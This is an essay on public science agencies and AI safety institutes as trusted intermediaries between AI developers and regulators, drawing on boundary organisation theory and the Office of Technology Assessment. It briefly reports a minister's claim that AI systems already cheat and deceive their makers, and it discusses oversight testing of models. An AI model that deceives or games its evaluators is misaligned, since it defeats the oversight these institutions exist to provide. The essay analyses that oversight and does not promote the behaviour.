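# Public science agencies as trusted intermediaries between AI developers and regulators

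## What public science agencies do and why AI testing has come to them

A public science agency is a government-funded research or measurement body that produces technical findings but does not license products or impose penalties. Examples include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States, Australia's Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO) and the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL). Their ordinary work has little to do with chatbots. NIST, for example, runs atomic clocks, certifies reference materials for food and medical laboratories, and investigates building collapses. But since 2023, several governments have asked these bodies, or new institutes on similar lines, to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and to work out how others should test it.

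Public science agencies that test AI models work between developers and regulators. Developers are the companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Regulators are public bodies that can make rules for companies and penalise those that break them, such as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The regulator wants to know what a model can do, and the developer has the model, so the agency needs the trust of both. Sociologists call such an agency a boundary organisation, meaning a body that works between science and politics and answers to both.

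### Evaluations, norms, standards and laws

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In one exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, a group of government institutes tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia drew on researchers from CSIRO's digital arm, Data61, and from four other organisations, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

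A simple test of this kind might check whether a model follows a rule against helping anyone break into a car. Testers write a few hundred requests for such help, translate them into ten languages, send them all to the model and count the refusals. If the model refuses 98% of the requests in English and 80% in Swahili, it follows the rule less reliably in Swahili, which matters in Kenya, where many people speak the language.

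But those two numbers depend on the testers' choices, and two competent teams could test the same model and report quite different figures. The testers had to decide whether a reply that opens with a refusal and then helps anyway counts as a refusal. They also had to decide whether to ask plainly or try to trick the model, and how often to repeat each request, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Someone also has to decide whether 80% is bad enough to matter.

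An evaluation norm is an accepted rule about what to test, how to test it, how to report the results and what counts as a pass. One example would be reporting results for each language separately, not only as an average. A norm doesn't have to be officially written down. It holds because the people who run tests and the people who read the results expect it of each other.

A voluntary industry standard is more formal because experts write it down and a recognised body approves and publishes it. The engineers' association IEEE produced the Wi-Fi standard, 802.11, this way. The law doesn't require manufacturers to follow it, but a router that didn't would be of little use. A law differs from both because the state can enforce it against people who never agreed to it.

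The three often build on each other. NIST led the investigation into the collapse of the Champlain Towers South apartment building in Florida. Such investigations end in recommendations, which a private body, the International Code Council, may then turn into model building codes. NIST's *Documentary Standards* explains that state laws often name the technical standards people must follow to comply. So an agency with no power over builders can still shape the rules they must follow. People who want NIST or its counterparts to settle how AI testing is done are mostly hoping for a similar result.

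### The agencies

NIST was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It is part of the Department of Commerce and so answers to the commerce secretary, a political appointee. According to IEEE's *NIST*, it does not regulate industries; it supplies measurements and frameworks that other organisations can choose to adopt. It also does not control other federal agencies' standards work, according to the Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System*. Most of its AI testing relevant here happens in one unit, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. NIST gives the centre the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical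 weapons. The centre is also meant to be industry's main point of contact in the government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, an unusual task for a measurement laboratory. A separate NIST programme tests AI models for quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026), *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*.

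CSIRO is Australia's general-purpose national research organisation. Under the 2022 version of the *Science and Industry Research Act 1949*, its main functions are to do research that helps industry, the community and national objectives, and to get the results used. A board sets its policy. The Governor-General appoints every board member except the chief executive, whom the board appoints after consulting the minister. The minister can give the board written directions, and the board must make sure CSIRO complies. CSIRO can also charge fees for research that others request. Its listed functions do not let it inspect a company, demand a document or impose a fine. CSIRO has a supporting role in AI testing. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which sits in the industry department, names it as a technical partner alongside the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency.

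A national metrology institute keeps a country's measurement standards (metrology is the science of measurement). These institutes include NPL in the UK, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) in Germany, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) in France, and NIST in the US. When a hospital weighs out a drug, the reading on its scale should be traceable to the national standard through a chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty. The institutes also show one another that their standards are equivalent, under a mutual recognition arrangement described by BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures. They report to different kinds of bodies. NPL is a public corporation owned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to NPL's *Corporate information*, and it works under a framework document agreed with the department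 and approved by the Treasury (NPL, 2025). In January 2026 NPL announced that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement for the government. NPL does not enforce rules, and its *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* places ongoing checks on whether AI products conform to the rules outside the likely remit of such institutes.

AI safety institutes are newer public bodies, and governments have put them in different places. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the UK, US and Japanese institutes share the same core. Each is a technical government institution that focuses on the safety of advanced AI, centres its work on evaluations and has no regulatory powers. The UK's, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organisation inside the science department that also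 owns the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), so its staff work for a minister. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before their release but cannot block a release. Kore and Dhawan note in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that its evaluations do not aim to certify a model as safe. The European Union's AI Office is the exception among these bodies because it both runs evaluations and regulates.

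### Why governments turned to them

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A year later, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a minister called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The UK had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. It renamed the taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time the UK hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The US announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues estimate that the US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024.

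One reason was that regulators lacked people with the expertise to test AI models. The same model may answer medical questions and give investment advice, so under the usual division of labour each sector's regulator would need its own experts on it. The Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* described UK regulators setting out separate approaches, with the Financial Conduct Authority pooling resources with three others. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* reported that the government had recruited a central team to assess risks across sectors. People who can test a frontier model are scarce and AI companies pay them very well, so it made more sense to gather a few dozen of them in one place than to recruit a handful for each regulator.

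The other reason was that developers controlled access to the models. A regulator can buy a toaster and test it, but a frontier model exists only on its developer's computers before release, and afterwards most outsiders can only send it messages. Without a law compelling access, governments had to ask for it. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, did so in 2023, and Kore and Dhawan credit him with securing commitments from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to let the government test models before release. The US centre reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and in May 2026 NIST announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The 2024 agreements were still in effect then, on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

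Developers were probably more willing to cooperate because the institutes could not fine them. Kore and Dhawan argue that focusing on scientific evaluation, without enforcement, allows a cooperative relationship with developers. The lack of enforcement powers also let governments avoid a debate about new regulation. The UK, for example, set up its institute while declining to regulate frontier development at all. For the same reason, some critics conclude that governments may use such institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation.

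Australia came later, and by then had a further reason to act quickly. In a July 2026 speech, the minister Andrew Charlton said AI systems were already cheating and deceiving in ways their makers never intended, and that governments should deal with this while it was still confined to the testing lab.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put as an argument, the case for giving this work to public science agencies runs as follows.

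1. Regulators need evidence that developers hold.
2. An intermediary that both sides accept can supply it.
3. A public science agency has measurement methods that carry over to AI.
4. It is independent enough of government.
5. It is independent enough of industry.
6. It can get the access it needs.
7. No other kind of body would do better.

Therefore, public science agencies can credibly set AI evaluation norms.

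"Credibly" means that the people who use a finding judge it technically sound. "Independent" means able to choose tests, reach findings and publish them without another party's permission. Independence comes in degrees, and premises 4 and 5 depend heavily on how much counts as "enough".

Regulators clearly need developers' evidence, given how they came to ask for it, but one intermediary may not be able to stay acceptable to both sides. A developer might welcome a tester for being lenient, which would give a regulator good reason to choose a different one.

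In its position paper, NPL claims that metrologists' practice of tracing a measurement from the primary standard to the point of use can apply to the life of an AI system, and that metrology institutes can work across competing companies without self-interest distorting the results. NPL is describing its own qualifications here, so these claims need outside support. But it also concedes that metrology's thoroughness makes rapid development difficult, that most metrology institutes lack in-house expertise on AI's social effects, and that competing with the big technology companies would be unwise.

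Some details in the portraits above cast doubt on the claims about independence. An Australian minister can direct CSIRO in writing. Peter Kyle, as the UK's science secretary, changed the UK institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" by ministerial statement. The White House removed the US centre's new director after four days in April 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Araujo and colleagues report a worry among analysts that the institutes' closeness to companies, though productive, might affect their impartiality. None of this settles whether the agencies are independent enough, which depends partly on how often ministers use their powers of direction.

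Agencies' access to AI models depends largely on agreements that developers entered voluntarily, which leaves open what happens when a test is likely to embarrass the company that has to permit it.

Premise 7 is a comparison, so showing that science agencies have real defects does not by itself defeat the argument. Private testing firms, regulators with their own laboratories and the developers themselves could all do some of this work. If each of them is more compromised than a science agency, the agency may still be the best choice available, though it would not follow that anyone should believe its findings.

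Premises 1 to 6 also don't establish the conclusion, because they could all be true of an agency that tests models well and reports privately to its own government. Setting norms requires more, because a norm exists only once other testers, developers and regulators adopt it. NIST has long dealt with this by supplying research and recommendations while consensus bodies of industry, government and academic experts write most standards. That process works when the experts already agree on roughly how to measure the thing in question, but for frontier AI they often do not.

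## What a boundary organisation is

The American political scientist David Guston developed the idea of a boundary organisation between 1999 and 2001 from two older ideas in the sociology of science. One is boundary work, in which scientists draw a line between science and other activities. The other is boundary objects, which people with different aims can use to work together without first agreeing.

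### Boundary work

Philosophers have long looked for a feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a theory is scientific only if evidence could in principle refute it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn instead studied how scientists draw the line in practice, when money or authority depends on it. He found that they emphasise different characteristics of science depending on the rival they are contrasting it with. He called this practice boundary work.

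John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science, competed with both the Church and engineers. He stressed science's empirical, useful facts when arguing against the Church, and its abstract theory when arguing against engineers, whose steam engines seemed to need no help from scientists. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of bad faith, because science includes both.

Another of his cases is closer to the work of a public science agency. In 1982 American officials feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting American research, and the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be presented at an optical engineering conference. A National Academy of Sciences panel argued that the government should leave university research alone because it produces basic knowledge, which contributes very little to Soviet weapons. In the same report, the panel reminded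 legislators that American technology depends on university research and hinted that this research needed more money. How sharply the panel separated basic from applied science depended on whether it was seeking freedom or funding.

A public science agency does boundary work whenever it calls its findings technical and leaves the decisions to ministers. In the car-theft test, counting the refusals looks technical, while deciding whether an 80% refusal rate in Swahili is good enough looks political. But an agency that publishes only an average across ten languages has already influenced that decision, because nobody can see the Swahili figure.

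If the line between science and politics can move this easily, people on each side may start to copy the other's habits without noticing. In a 2001 article that STS Infrastructures excerpts, Guston called these risks the politicisation of science and the scientification of politics. He didn't think a clean separation was possible or desirable, so he looked for ways to keep the line reasonably steady.

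### Boundary objects

Star and Griesemer's *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989) examines the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, which Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know how the environment determines where species live. He needed thousands of specimens to find out, but most of the people who could supply them had other interests. Amateur collectors liked camping trips and wanted to preserve California's wildlife, while trappers and farmers wanted to be paid.

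Grinnell responded by standardising the method. Collectors filled in a form for each animal, recording where and when they had caught it. They didn't need to know any evolutionary biology, and he could still use their records to test his ideas.

The specimens, forms and maps that passed between these groups were boundary objects. In Star and Griesemer's definition, a boundary object is flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs and robust enough to keep a common identity across the groups. For example, the collectors' maps of California showed campsites and trails, while the biologists filled in the same outline with ecological zones, without either group having to persuade the other.

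A developer's engineers might use an AI evaluation report to decide what to retrain, and a financial regulator might use the same report to decide whether banks can use the model to talk to customers. Both could use it even if they disagreed completely about how dangerous AI is, as long as it described the test precisely enough for them to understand it the same way.

Guston also borrowed the idea of a standardised package, which is sturdier because it changes how people on both sides work. His example is a model agreement for joint research between government scientists and private firms. The technology transfer office at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) first negotiated these agreements one by one and later wrote a template. The testing agreements between the US centre and AI developers are similar. Such agreements depend on both sides continuing to consent. Guston wanted something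 that would hold when one side lost enthusiasm, so he proposed an organisation.

### Guston's three criteria

Guston set out the criteria in his introduction to Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*. A boundary organisation:

1. provides the opportunity, and sometimes the incentives, for people to create and use boundary objects and standardised packages;
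2. involves people from both sides of the boundary, as well as professionals who often mediate between them;
3. exists at the frontier between the relatively different social worlds of politics and science, and has distinct lines of accountability to each.

Many ordinary bodies meet the first two. The third is more demanding, but the county educators of the American farm advice service meet it. For the same workshop, David Cash studied them in parts of Nebraska, Kansas and Texas where farmers were draining a shared aquifer. A county educator passes research on to farmers and farmers' questions back to researchers. The state agricultural college employs the educator, which gives the scientists some influence over the educator's work. An elected county committee helps to set the educator's priorities and can recommend that the college hire or fire, which gives the farmers influence too, so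 an educator who served only one side would face complaints from the other.

### Why two principals should keep an organisation steady

The third criterion rests on an economic theory of delegation. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, defines a principal as someone who needs a task done but can't do it directly, and an agent as the person who takes the task on. Patients are principals and their doctors are agents. Politicians who want research done are principals too, and scientists are their agents.

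Agents usually know more about the work than principals do, which causes two problems. The first is adverse selection, in which a principal chooses the wrong agent, as when a patient with no medical knowledge picks a doctor who offers a pleasant but useless remedy. The second is moral hazard, in which a principal chooses a good agent who then slacks, cheats or pursues some other interest. Scientists, for example, sometimes set aside money from one project to explore something they find more interesting. Principals can offer incentives and monitor the work, but both cost money and neither is perfect.

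Braun and Guston (2003), in *Principal–agent theory and research policy*, describe a game that the science policy scholar Barend van der Meulen used to show how unstable the relationship between government and scientists can be. The government can trust scientists or monitor them, and the scientists can comply or not. If the government trusts them, they are tempted to do as they like. If they do, the government is better off monitoring. Monitoring makes them comply, but then the government is paying for checks that find nothing, so it is tempted to trust them again. At every combination of choices, at least one side gains by switching. Van der Meulen found steadier outcomes when the two sides expect to deal with each other for years, and he thought a funding agency between them could help.

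Guston gave boundary organisations a similar stabilising role. The organisation's two principals, politicians and researchers, rely on it for different things. It can show politicians that researchers are serving their goals, and it can help researchers get their work supported. If its staff favour one principal too much, the other has a reason to withdraw, so the staff have a reason to keep both reasonably content. On this view, the organisation is stable because it answers to two outside authorities. This differs from the usual advice to keep politics away from science, and from independence in the sense of being free to publish without anyone's permission.

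Having two principals doesn't guarantee a balance, though. Braun and Guston note that an agent with several principals has an advantage over them and so more room to shirk. They also write that research councils, which distribute public money for science, seemed captured by scientists after the Second World War and, by 2003, increasingly by politicians. They expected either kind of capture to destabilise the arrangement eventually.

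### The Office of Technology Assessment

Guston illustrated the stability argument with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created in 1972 to supply it with unbiased information about the effects of new technologies. Committee chairs typically requested its studies, and a board of six Democrats and six Republicans approved them. In 1995 the OTA had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*.

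The Office of Technology Assessment published about 750 reports and other papers, on subjects from acid rain to police body armour. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), critics called the reports slow and some of them biased. But the agency's general reputation was good. In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, found that it was "considered highly credible by members of both parties" (quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise*, 2019).

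Guston argued that having to satisfy both parties kept OTA from becoming partisan, as other policy analysis bodies had. A report that favoured one party would annoy half the board, so the staff worked through the parties' differences on each study and wrote something that either could use. Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* also uses OTA to argue that an institution's structure shapes how its experts behave.

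Then the Republicans won control of Congress and promised to shrink the government. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties (*Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*). Board members from both parties defended the office, and several introduced amendments to fund it. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's vice-chairman, wrote in a letter in OTA's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) that they had fallen a few votes short. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

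People still disagree about why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Harvard Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) describes the closure as a largely symbolic saving, while Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) blames a political grudge. In the debate at the time, critics mainly argued that OTA duplicated other bodies' work. Cato Unbound adds an explanation that is harder to reconcile with Guston's account. It says OTA was easy to cut because it had avoided taking firm stands and, quoting Bimber, because its part in making policy was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of its sister agencies. If this is right, OTA's neutrality kept both parties content but also meant that neither needed it very much.

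Guston's stability claim has two parts. The first is that an organisation with two principals won't drift towards either, and OTA's record fits this well. The second is that such an organisation will survive outside pressure, which OTA failed to do in 1995. Guston attributed its closure mainly to fiscal discipline, but a new majority looking for savings is the sort of outside pressure that a stable organisation is supposed to withstand.

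The theory can be partly defended. OTA's principals were two political parties, so Guston presented it only as an analogy for an organisation between politics and science. It also lasted more than twenty years and nearly survived, so two-sided support may have prolonged its life, though one case can't show this. Even so, OTA suggests the theory should add that two principals protect an organisation only if neither can close it alone and enough people need it. Both parties drew on the same budget, and whichever had the majority could close the office over the other's objections. The board had 12 of Congress's 535 members, and one complaint was that OTA served a narrow constituency.

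Congress still wanted technology assessments. From 2002 it directed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its much larger audit agency, to build up this work, and in 2019 the GAO set up a dedicated unit with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. The same year the House voted $6 million to revive OTA, but the final budget left the money out.

### How it differs from its neighbours

A boundary organisation depends on a company's goodwill in a way that a regulator doesn't, because a regulator can compel the company. An advisory panel is a group of outside experts, including scientists, whom a government brings together to answer its questions. The government is the panel's only client and can ignore its advice.

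A standards committee, like the one behind Wi-Fi, comes closer to being a boundary organisation. It gets rival companies to agree on a standard that each can use for its own purposes, which makes the standard a good boundary object. But the members mostly answer to their employers, and the committee usually isn't accountable to politicians.

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal proposed a different model in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), with three parties: a regulator, a target whose behaviour the regulator wants to change, and an intermediary that helps the regulator change it. A private firm that certifies factories under safety rules is an intermediary in this sense. An intermediary need not do any science, and the target may pay it.

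For AI, Abbott and his colleagues' model has an obvious role for developers, as the target of regulation, but no particular role for scientists, while Guston's has a role for scientists but none for developers. UK AISI fits neither model well. The UK has declined to regulate frontier development, so the institute has no regulator in that area to assist.

### Do the AI testing bodies qualify?

They meet the first two criteria fairly easily. Singapore, Japan and the UK led a joint test of models in different languages, which produced methods and results that several governments could use. UK AISI works with developers' staff as well as its own researchers, and it works alongside officials who can report findings to ministers.

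Guston's third criterion is harder for a unit inside a ministry to meet. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, proposes specifying who pays, who appoints and who can dismiss. For UK AISI, the science department is ultimately responsible for all three. The US centre answers to the Department of Commerce through NIST, and the White House has already removed one of its directors. The paper also distinguishes having to explain one's conduct from facing consequences if it is inadequate. Outside scientists can ask UK AISI to explain a result and can criticise it in public, but they can't cut its budget or replace its head, so on a strict reading it doesn't meet the third criterion.

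Guston sometimes read the criterion more loosely. In the Guston and colleagues report, he treated the scientific community as a principal of a climate forecasting institute, partly because scientists judged its technical skill and could decline to be its research partners. AI researchers have similar influence over UK AISI, and probably more, since the institute competes for them with companies that pay far higher salaries. But nearly every government laboratory needs the respect of scientists, so on this reading even an army weapons laboratory has two principals, and the criterion no longer distinguishes boundary organisations from most other government laboratories.

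In *Toward a general theory of boundary work*, Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010) studied an international research programme on tropical forests. Some of its local scientists worked for national ministries with strong political agendas, which often cast doubt on whether they could do independent research, or be seen to do it. In those cases, the programme's main task was to strengthen the boundary between the scientists' research and their employers' politics. Araujo and colleagues suggest that being inside government may have made the first AI safety institutes harder for particular interests to capture than industry-led bodies would be. A ministry can protect a testing unit from companies' influence while exposing it to influence from ministers.

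Developers raise a different difficulty. They employ many of the leading AI scientists and publish research, so one could put them on the science side of the boundary. But they also sell the models that the agency tests and control its access to those models before release. This looks like a principal's power, since they can withdraw something the agency needs to do its work. If they are principals, the agency answers to the companies it is testing. This arrangement has precedents, such as the Health Effects Institute, which American carmakers and the US environmental regulator funded in equal shares.

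Guston's theory needs some work to cover three principals. The closest attempt is Dietmar Braun's account of research councils, which Braun and Guston summarise. Braun objected to treating a council's dealings with government and with scientists as separate contracts, because each affects the other. If a council sides with scientists, ministers change how they manage the council, and the scientists then change how they cooperate. Similarly, if an AI testing institute kept a company's embarrassing results quiet, ministers might tighten their control over the institute, and the company might then share less.

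Two of the three principals may also agree. A government that wants its AI companies to succeed may be as keen as they are to avoid a damaging report. The US centre already has the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation, which puts the government and the developers on the same side of at least one question. Scientists, who control neither the budget nor the models, are the easiest to overrule. The opposing pressures that are supposed to keep the organisation balanced could then push it in one direction.

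Clark and colleagues describe a successful case with more than two parties. In Sumberjaya, in Sumatra, coffee farmers had cleared forest that the state wanted to protect, and police had evicted some of them. Farmers, regional officials, campaign groups and national forestry experts distrusted one another so much that no domestic institution was acceptable to all of them as a guarantor. The researchers built trust with each party separately. They showed that coffee farms with mixed trees could give farmers an income and still protect the watershed, and this finding became the basis for legal permits that everyone accepted. But the effort's success depended much more on the commitment and reputation of a few individuals than on any formal mechanism, and Clark and colleagues were unsure whether it would outlast them. The case shows that an intermediary can serve four wary parties at once, but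 it gives little support to the idea that formal accountability keeps an intermediary stable.

### Objections to the concept

Critics have complained that the criteria are vague, and some of this difficulty was apparent at Guston's own workshop. Susanne Moser examined Sea Grant, an American programme that advises coastal communities, and concluded that it was not automatically a boundary organisation. Nobody had designed it as one, though it came to play the role. William Clark, who ran the parent project, worried that the word "organisation" draws attention to structure when success often depends on process. More recently, Bernstein and Compagnon (2017) asked in *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* how useful the concept is in international relations. Clark's point suggests asking how a body does its work before asking whether it deserves the label. For UK AISI, that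 means checking who chooses its tests and who sees the results, whatever its formal status.

A worse problem is that the definition can end up including success. Guston said that a successful boundary organisation pleases both sets of principals and stays stable. Charles Powers, who helped to found the Health Effects Institute, went further at the workshop, saying that a body must put competent truth-seeking above its own survival to be a boundary organisation at all. By that standard a captured agency was never a boundary organisation, so no failure could count against the theory. In fairness, Guston and colleagues presented the workshop as a check on whether such organisations exist, and left formal testing for later. But a search for organisations that fit the criteria will mostly find ones that survived, which is part of the reason to pay so much attention to OTA, an agency that did not.

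The evidence also comes from a narrow range of subjects. The workshop's five cases concerned vehicle pollution, farm water, coasts, seasonal forecasts and climate negotiations, and White et al. list climate, health, agriculture and water as fields in which scholars developed the theory. This criticism is a little overstated, because Guston's own early cases were the US Office of Research Integrity and the technology transfer office at NIH, neither of them an environmental body. Clark and colleagues, including Guston, accepted much of the criticism. They wrote that most of the evidence came from single local or national cases, mainly in a few countries of Europe and North America, and they studied the forest programme partly to see whether the lessons held elsewhere. They found that the usual advice on participation, accountability and boundary objects broadly held, but that the best way to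 follow it varied with the circumstances. None of these cases involved a company deciding whether to hand over its most valuable product for testing.

Clark Miller argued that science and politics are each made up of very different institutions, and he rejected the picture of two worlds with a boundary between them. He studied the science advisory body of the UN climate convention, where government delegates settle matters such as how countries should count their greenhouse gas emissions. That question mixes facts and values throughout, because someone must decide what is worth measuring as well as how to measure it. Miller argued that what matters is how a body handles these mixtures, which he called hybrid management. It includes combining technical and political judgements into a usable standard, exposing the assumptions hidden in scientific claims, deciding which institution should settle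 which question, and making the results believable to different audiences.

Miller's approach suits AI evaluation rather well. A pass mark for a safety test is the kind of mixture he had in mind, and his approach doesn't require anyone to decide whether developers belong to science, politics or a third world. He also thought that Guston made these organisations look weaker than they are, since the climate body could shape both research and policy. That may not be true of an AI institute that tests models by invitation. The climate body's members represented governments and could make rules by consensus, so it had much more to bargain with.

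Clark and colleagues kept the idea of a boundary and split the work into six kinds, according to who supplies the knowledge and what people use it for. Researchers who only want to understand something need credible findings. A single decision-maker, such as a farmer or a minister, also needs them to be relevant. When several parties with conflicting interests will bargain over the findings, each must also believe that the process is legitimate, meaning that nobody has rigged it. The hardest kind has many suppliers and many users of knowledge. Frontier AI testing is this kind because developers, government institutes and academics all produce results, and the companies, regulators and governments that use them want different things.

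## What makes an intermediary's findings trusted

David Cash, who studied the county educators on the Great Plains, later worked with William Clark and others on the wider question of why decision-makers use some scientific findings and ignore others. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) concluded that a finding needs credibility, relevance and legitimacy. Users judge all three for themselves, so the same report can do well with one audience and badly with another.

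### The three qualities

A finding is credible if its users think it is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is relevant, or "salient" in the literature, if it bears on a choice they face. Farmers, for example, need to know when rain will come as well as how much will fall, and even a perfect forecast comes too late to guide planting if they have already planted. A finding is legitimate if its users think the process that produced it was unbiased and fair, and considered the interests and circumstances of the people affected.

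An outside researcher might question the credibility of the car-theft test, doubting that the testers counted the refusals properly. A Kenyan banking regulator might accept the count but question whether a test about car theft is relevant to a chatbot that handles loans. The developer might accept both the count and the test's relevance but object that the testers chose its model and not a competitor's.

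Most users can't check technical work themselves, so they judge its credibility "by proxy", as Cash and colleagues put it. They look at who took part, whether the process resembled science or a negotiation between interests, and whether the organisation has been right before. AI testers have difficulty building a track record. Anyone can compare a seasonal forecast with the rain that falls, but if a tester reports that a model can't help anyone make a chemical weapon, years may pass without an event that confirms or refutes the finding. AI testers therefore depend more on the other proxies, and on other people repeating their work.

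### What the cases found

The 2002 paper drew on four sets of cases. In south-west Nebraska, a local water district and the county educator brought farmers and government scientists together to model the shrinking aquifer. The farmers supplied questions, such as what would happen if they switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists did the complex modelling and had their peers review it, while local technicians measured the wells. By the late 1990s, several water districts in Texas wanted to limit pumping, but they had no such links with scientists and lacked the evidence to convince their own constituents.

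A second comparison concerned forecasts of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall. A centre founded in 1994 for Hawaii, Guam and other Pacific islands met regularly with local water managers and used their measurements in its forecasts. In southern Africa, an institute at Columbia University did part of this work. The institute struggled because it was foreign, and many farmers got forecasts late or didn't know how to interpret them.

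Of the four cases, the North Atlantic fisheries are the closest to AI testing. Before cod stocks collapsed off Newfoundland and Labrador, the official estimates used catch data from the offshore fleet. Inshore fishermen had seen their own catches fall, but the procedure had no way to include their observations. They doubted the estimates and thought the process was unfair. The scientific committee was part of the Canadian fisheries department, and fishermen who considered the department political thought the same of its scientists.

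Cash and colleagues concluded from this that, in general, the closer scientists are to the officials they advise, the more those officials tend to trust them. But if outsiders see the officials as political, the scientists can lose everyone else's trust. UK AISI's position inside the science department could likewise make its results easier for ministers to believe and use, but harder for a developer or campaign group that distrusts the government.

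### Trade-offs

Attempts to make findings more relevant, credible or fair often damage one of the other two qualities. Letting decision-makers help choose the questions makes the answers more relevant, but the work may look political. Testers who exclude outsiders to protect their credibility may study questions that nobody needs answered, and the people they excluded may call the process unfair.

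For example, plant breeders at an international maize and wheat centre worried that involving farmers would make it impossible to standardise their trials. Their experiments stayed credible to other scientists, but the crops often lacked the taste and storage qualities that farmers wanted. The centre then began trying several ways of sharing the work with farmers, though in 2002 it was too early to know which struck the best balance.

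The qualities can also improve together. The Pacific forecasts became more believable because local managers had supplied some of the data. Preliminary interviews suggested that the Canadian fisheries department's assessments gained both legitimacy and credibility after it opened them to more people. Participation seems to help when newcomers know something the experts don't, and to hurt when they mainly have a stake in the answer. AI developers have both useful knowledge and a stake. Their engineers know how to get the best performance from a model, and testers need that knowledge to avoid underestimating it, but the companies would usually like the model's dangerous abilities to look small.

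Jebeile (2024), in *From regional climate models to usable information*, a study of Swiss climate scenarios, argues that legitimacy can be increased without losing credibility, but relevance can't. A Swiss farmer cares about drought in one valley. To estimate it, scientists must assume a path for emissions, run a global climate model, refine its output for the region and then to a two-kilometre grid, and convert rainfall and heat into soil moisture. Each step adds uncertainty, so more useful answers are less certain. The same holds for AI. Testers can measure a model's refusal rate in Swahili quite precisely. Estimating how many more cars thieves would steal in Nairobi, which is closer to what a Kenyan minister wants to know, requires guessing how many thieves would ask a chatbot and how many of those would learn anything new.

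### The threshold claim

According to Cash and colleagues, a finding influences action only if it has enough of all three qualities for several audiences at once. A high score on two doesn't make up for a very low score on the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, had little influence because the governments it was meant for weren't interested in the questions its scientists had asked. In the early years of the UN's climate panel, participants from developing countries questioned its work because so few of their own scientists were involved.

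A public science agency that hires better scientists raises its credibility, but the extra skill won't help much if developers or foreign governments think its process is rigged.

The evidence for strict thresholds is weaker than the evidence that all three qualities matter. Cash and colleagues said that thresholds exist and vary by issue and over time, but not where they lie. So whenever users ignore a finding, an analyst can decide afterwards that one quality must have been too low. In *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces* (2015), Heink, Marquard and colleagues call the three concepts "hazy" and note that people use them in different senses. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash and others made the more cautious claim that efforts to use science are more likely to work when they strengthen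 all three qualities together. That paper drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on volcano warnings.

The thresholds probably also depend on what other evidence is available. A regulator with none about a frontier model may act on a finding that it considers barely adequate and would ignore if it had a better one.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

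All three qualities describe what users believe, and users can be wrong. A tester with an impressive name, smart reports and well-run consultations could satisfy every audience and still produce bad results.

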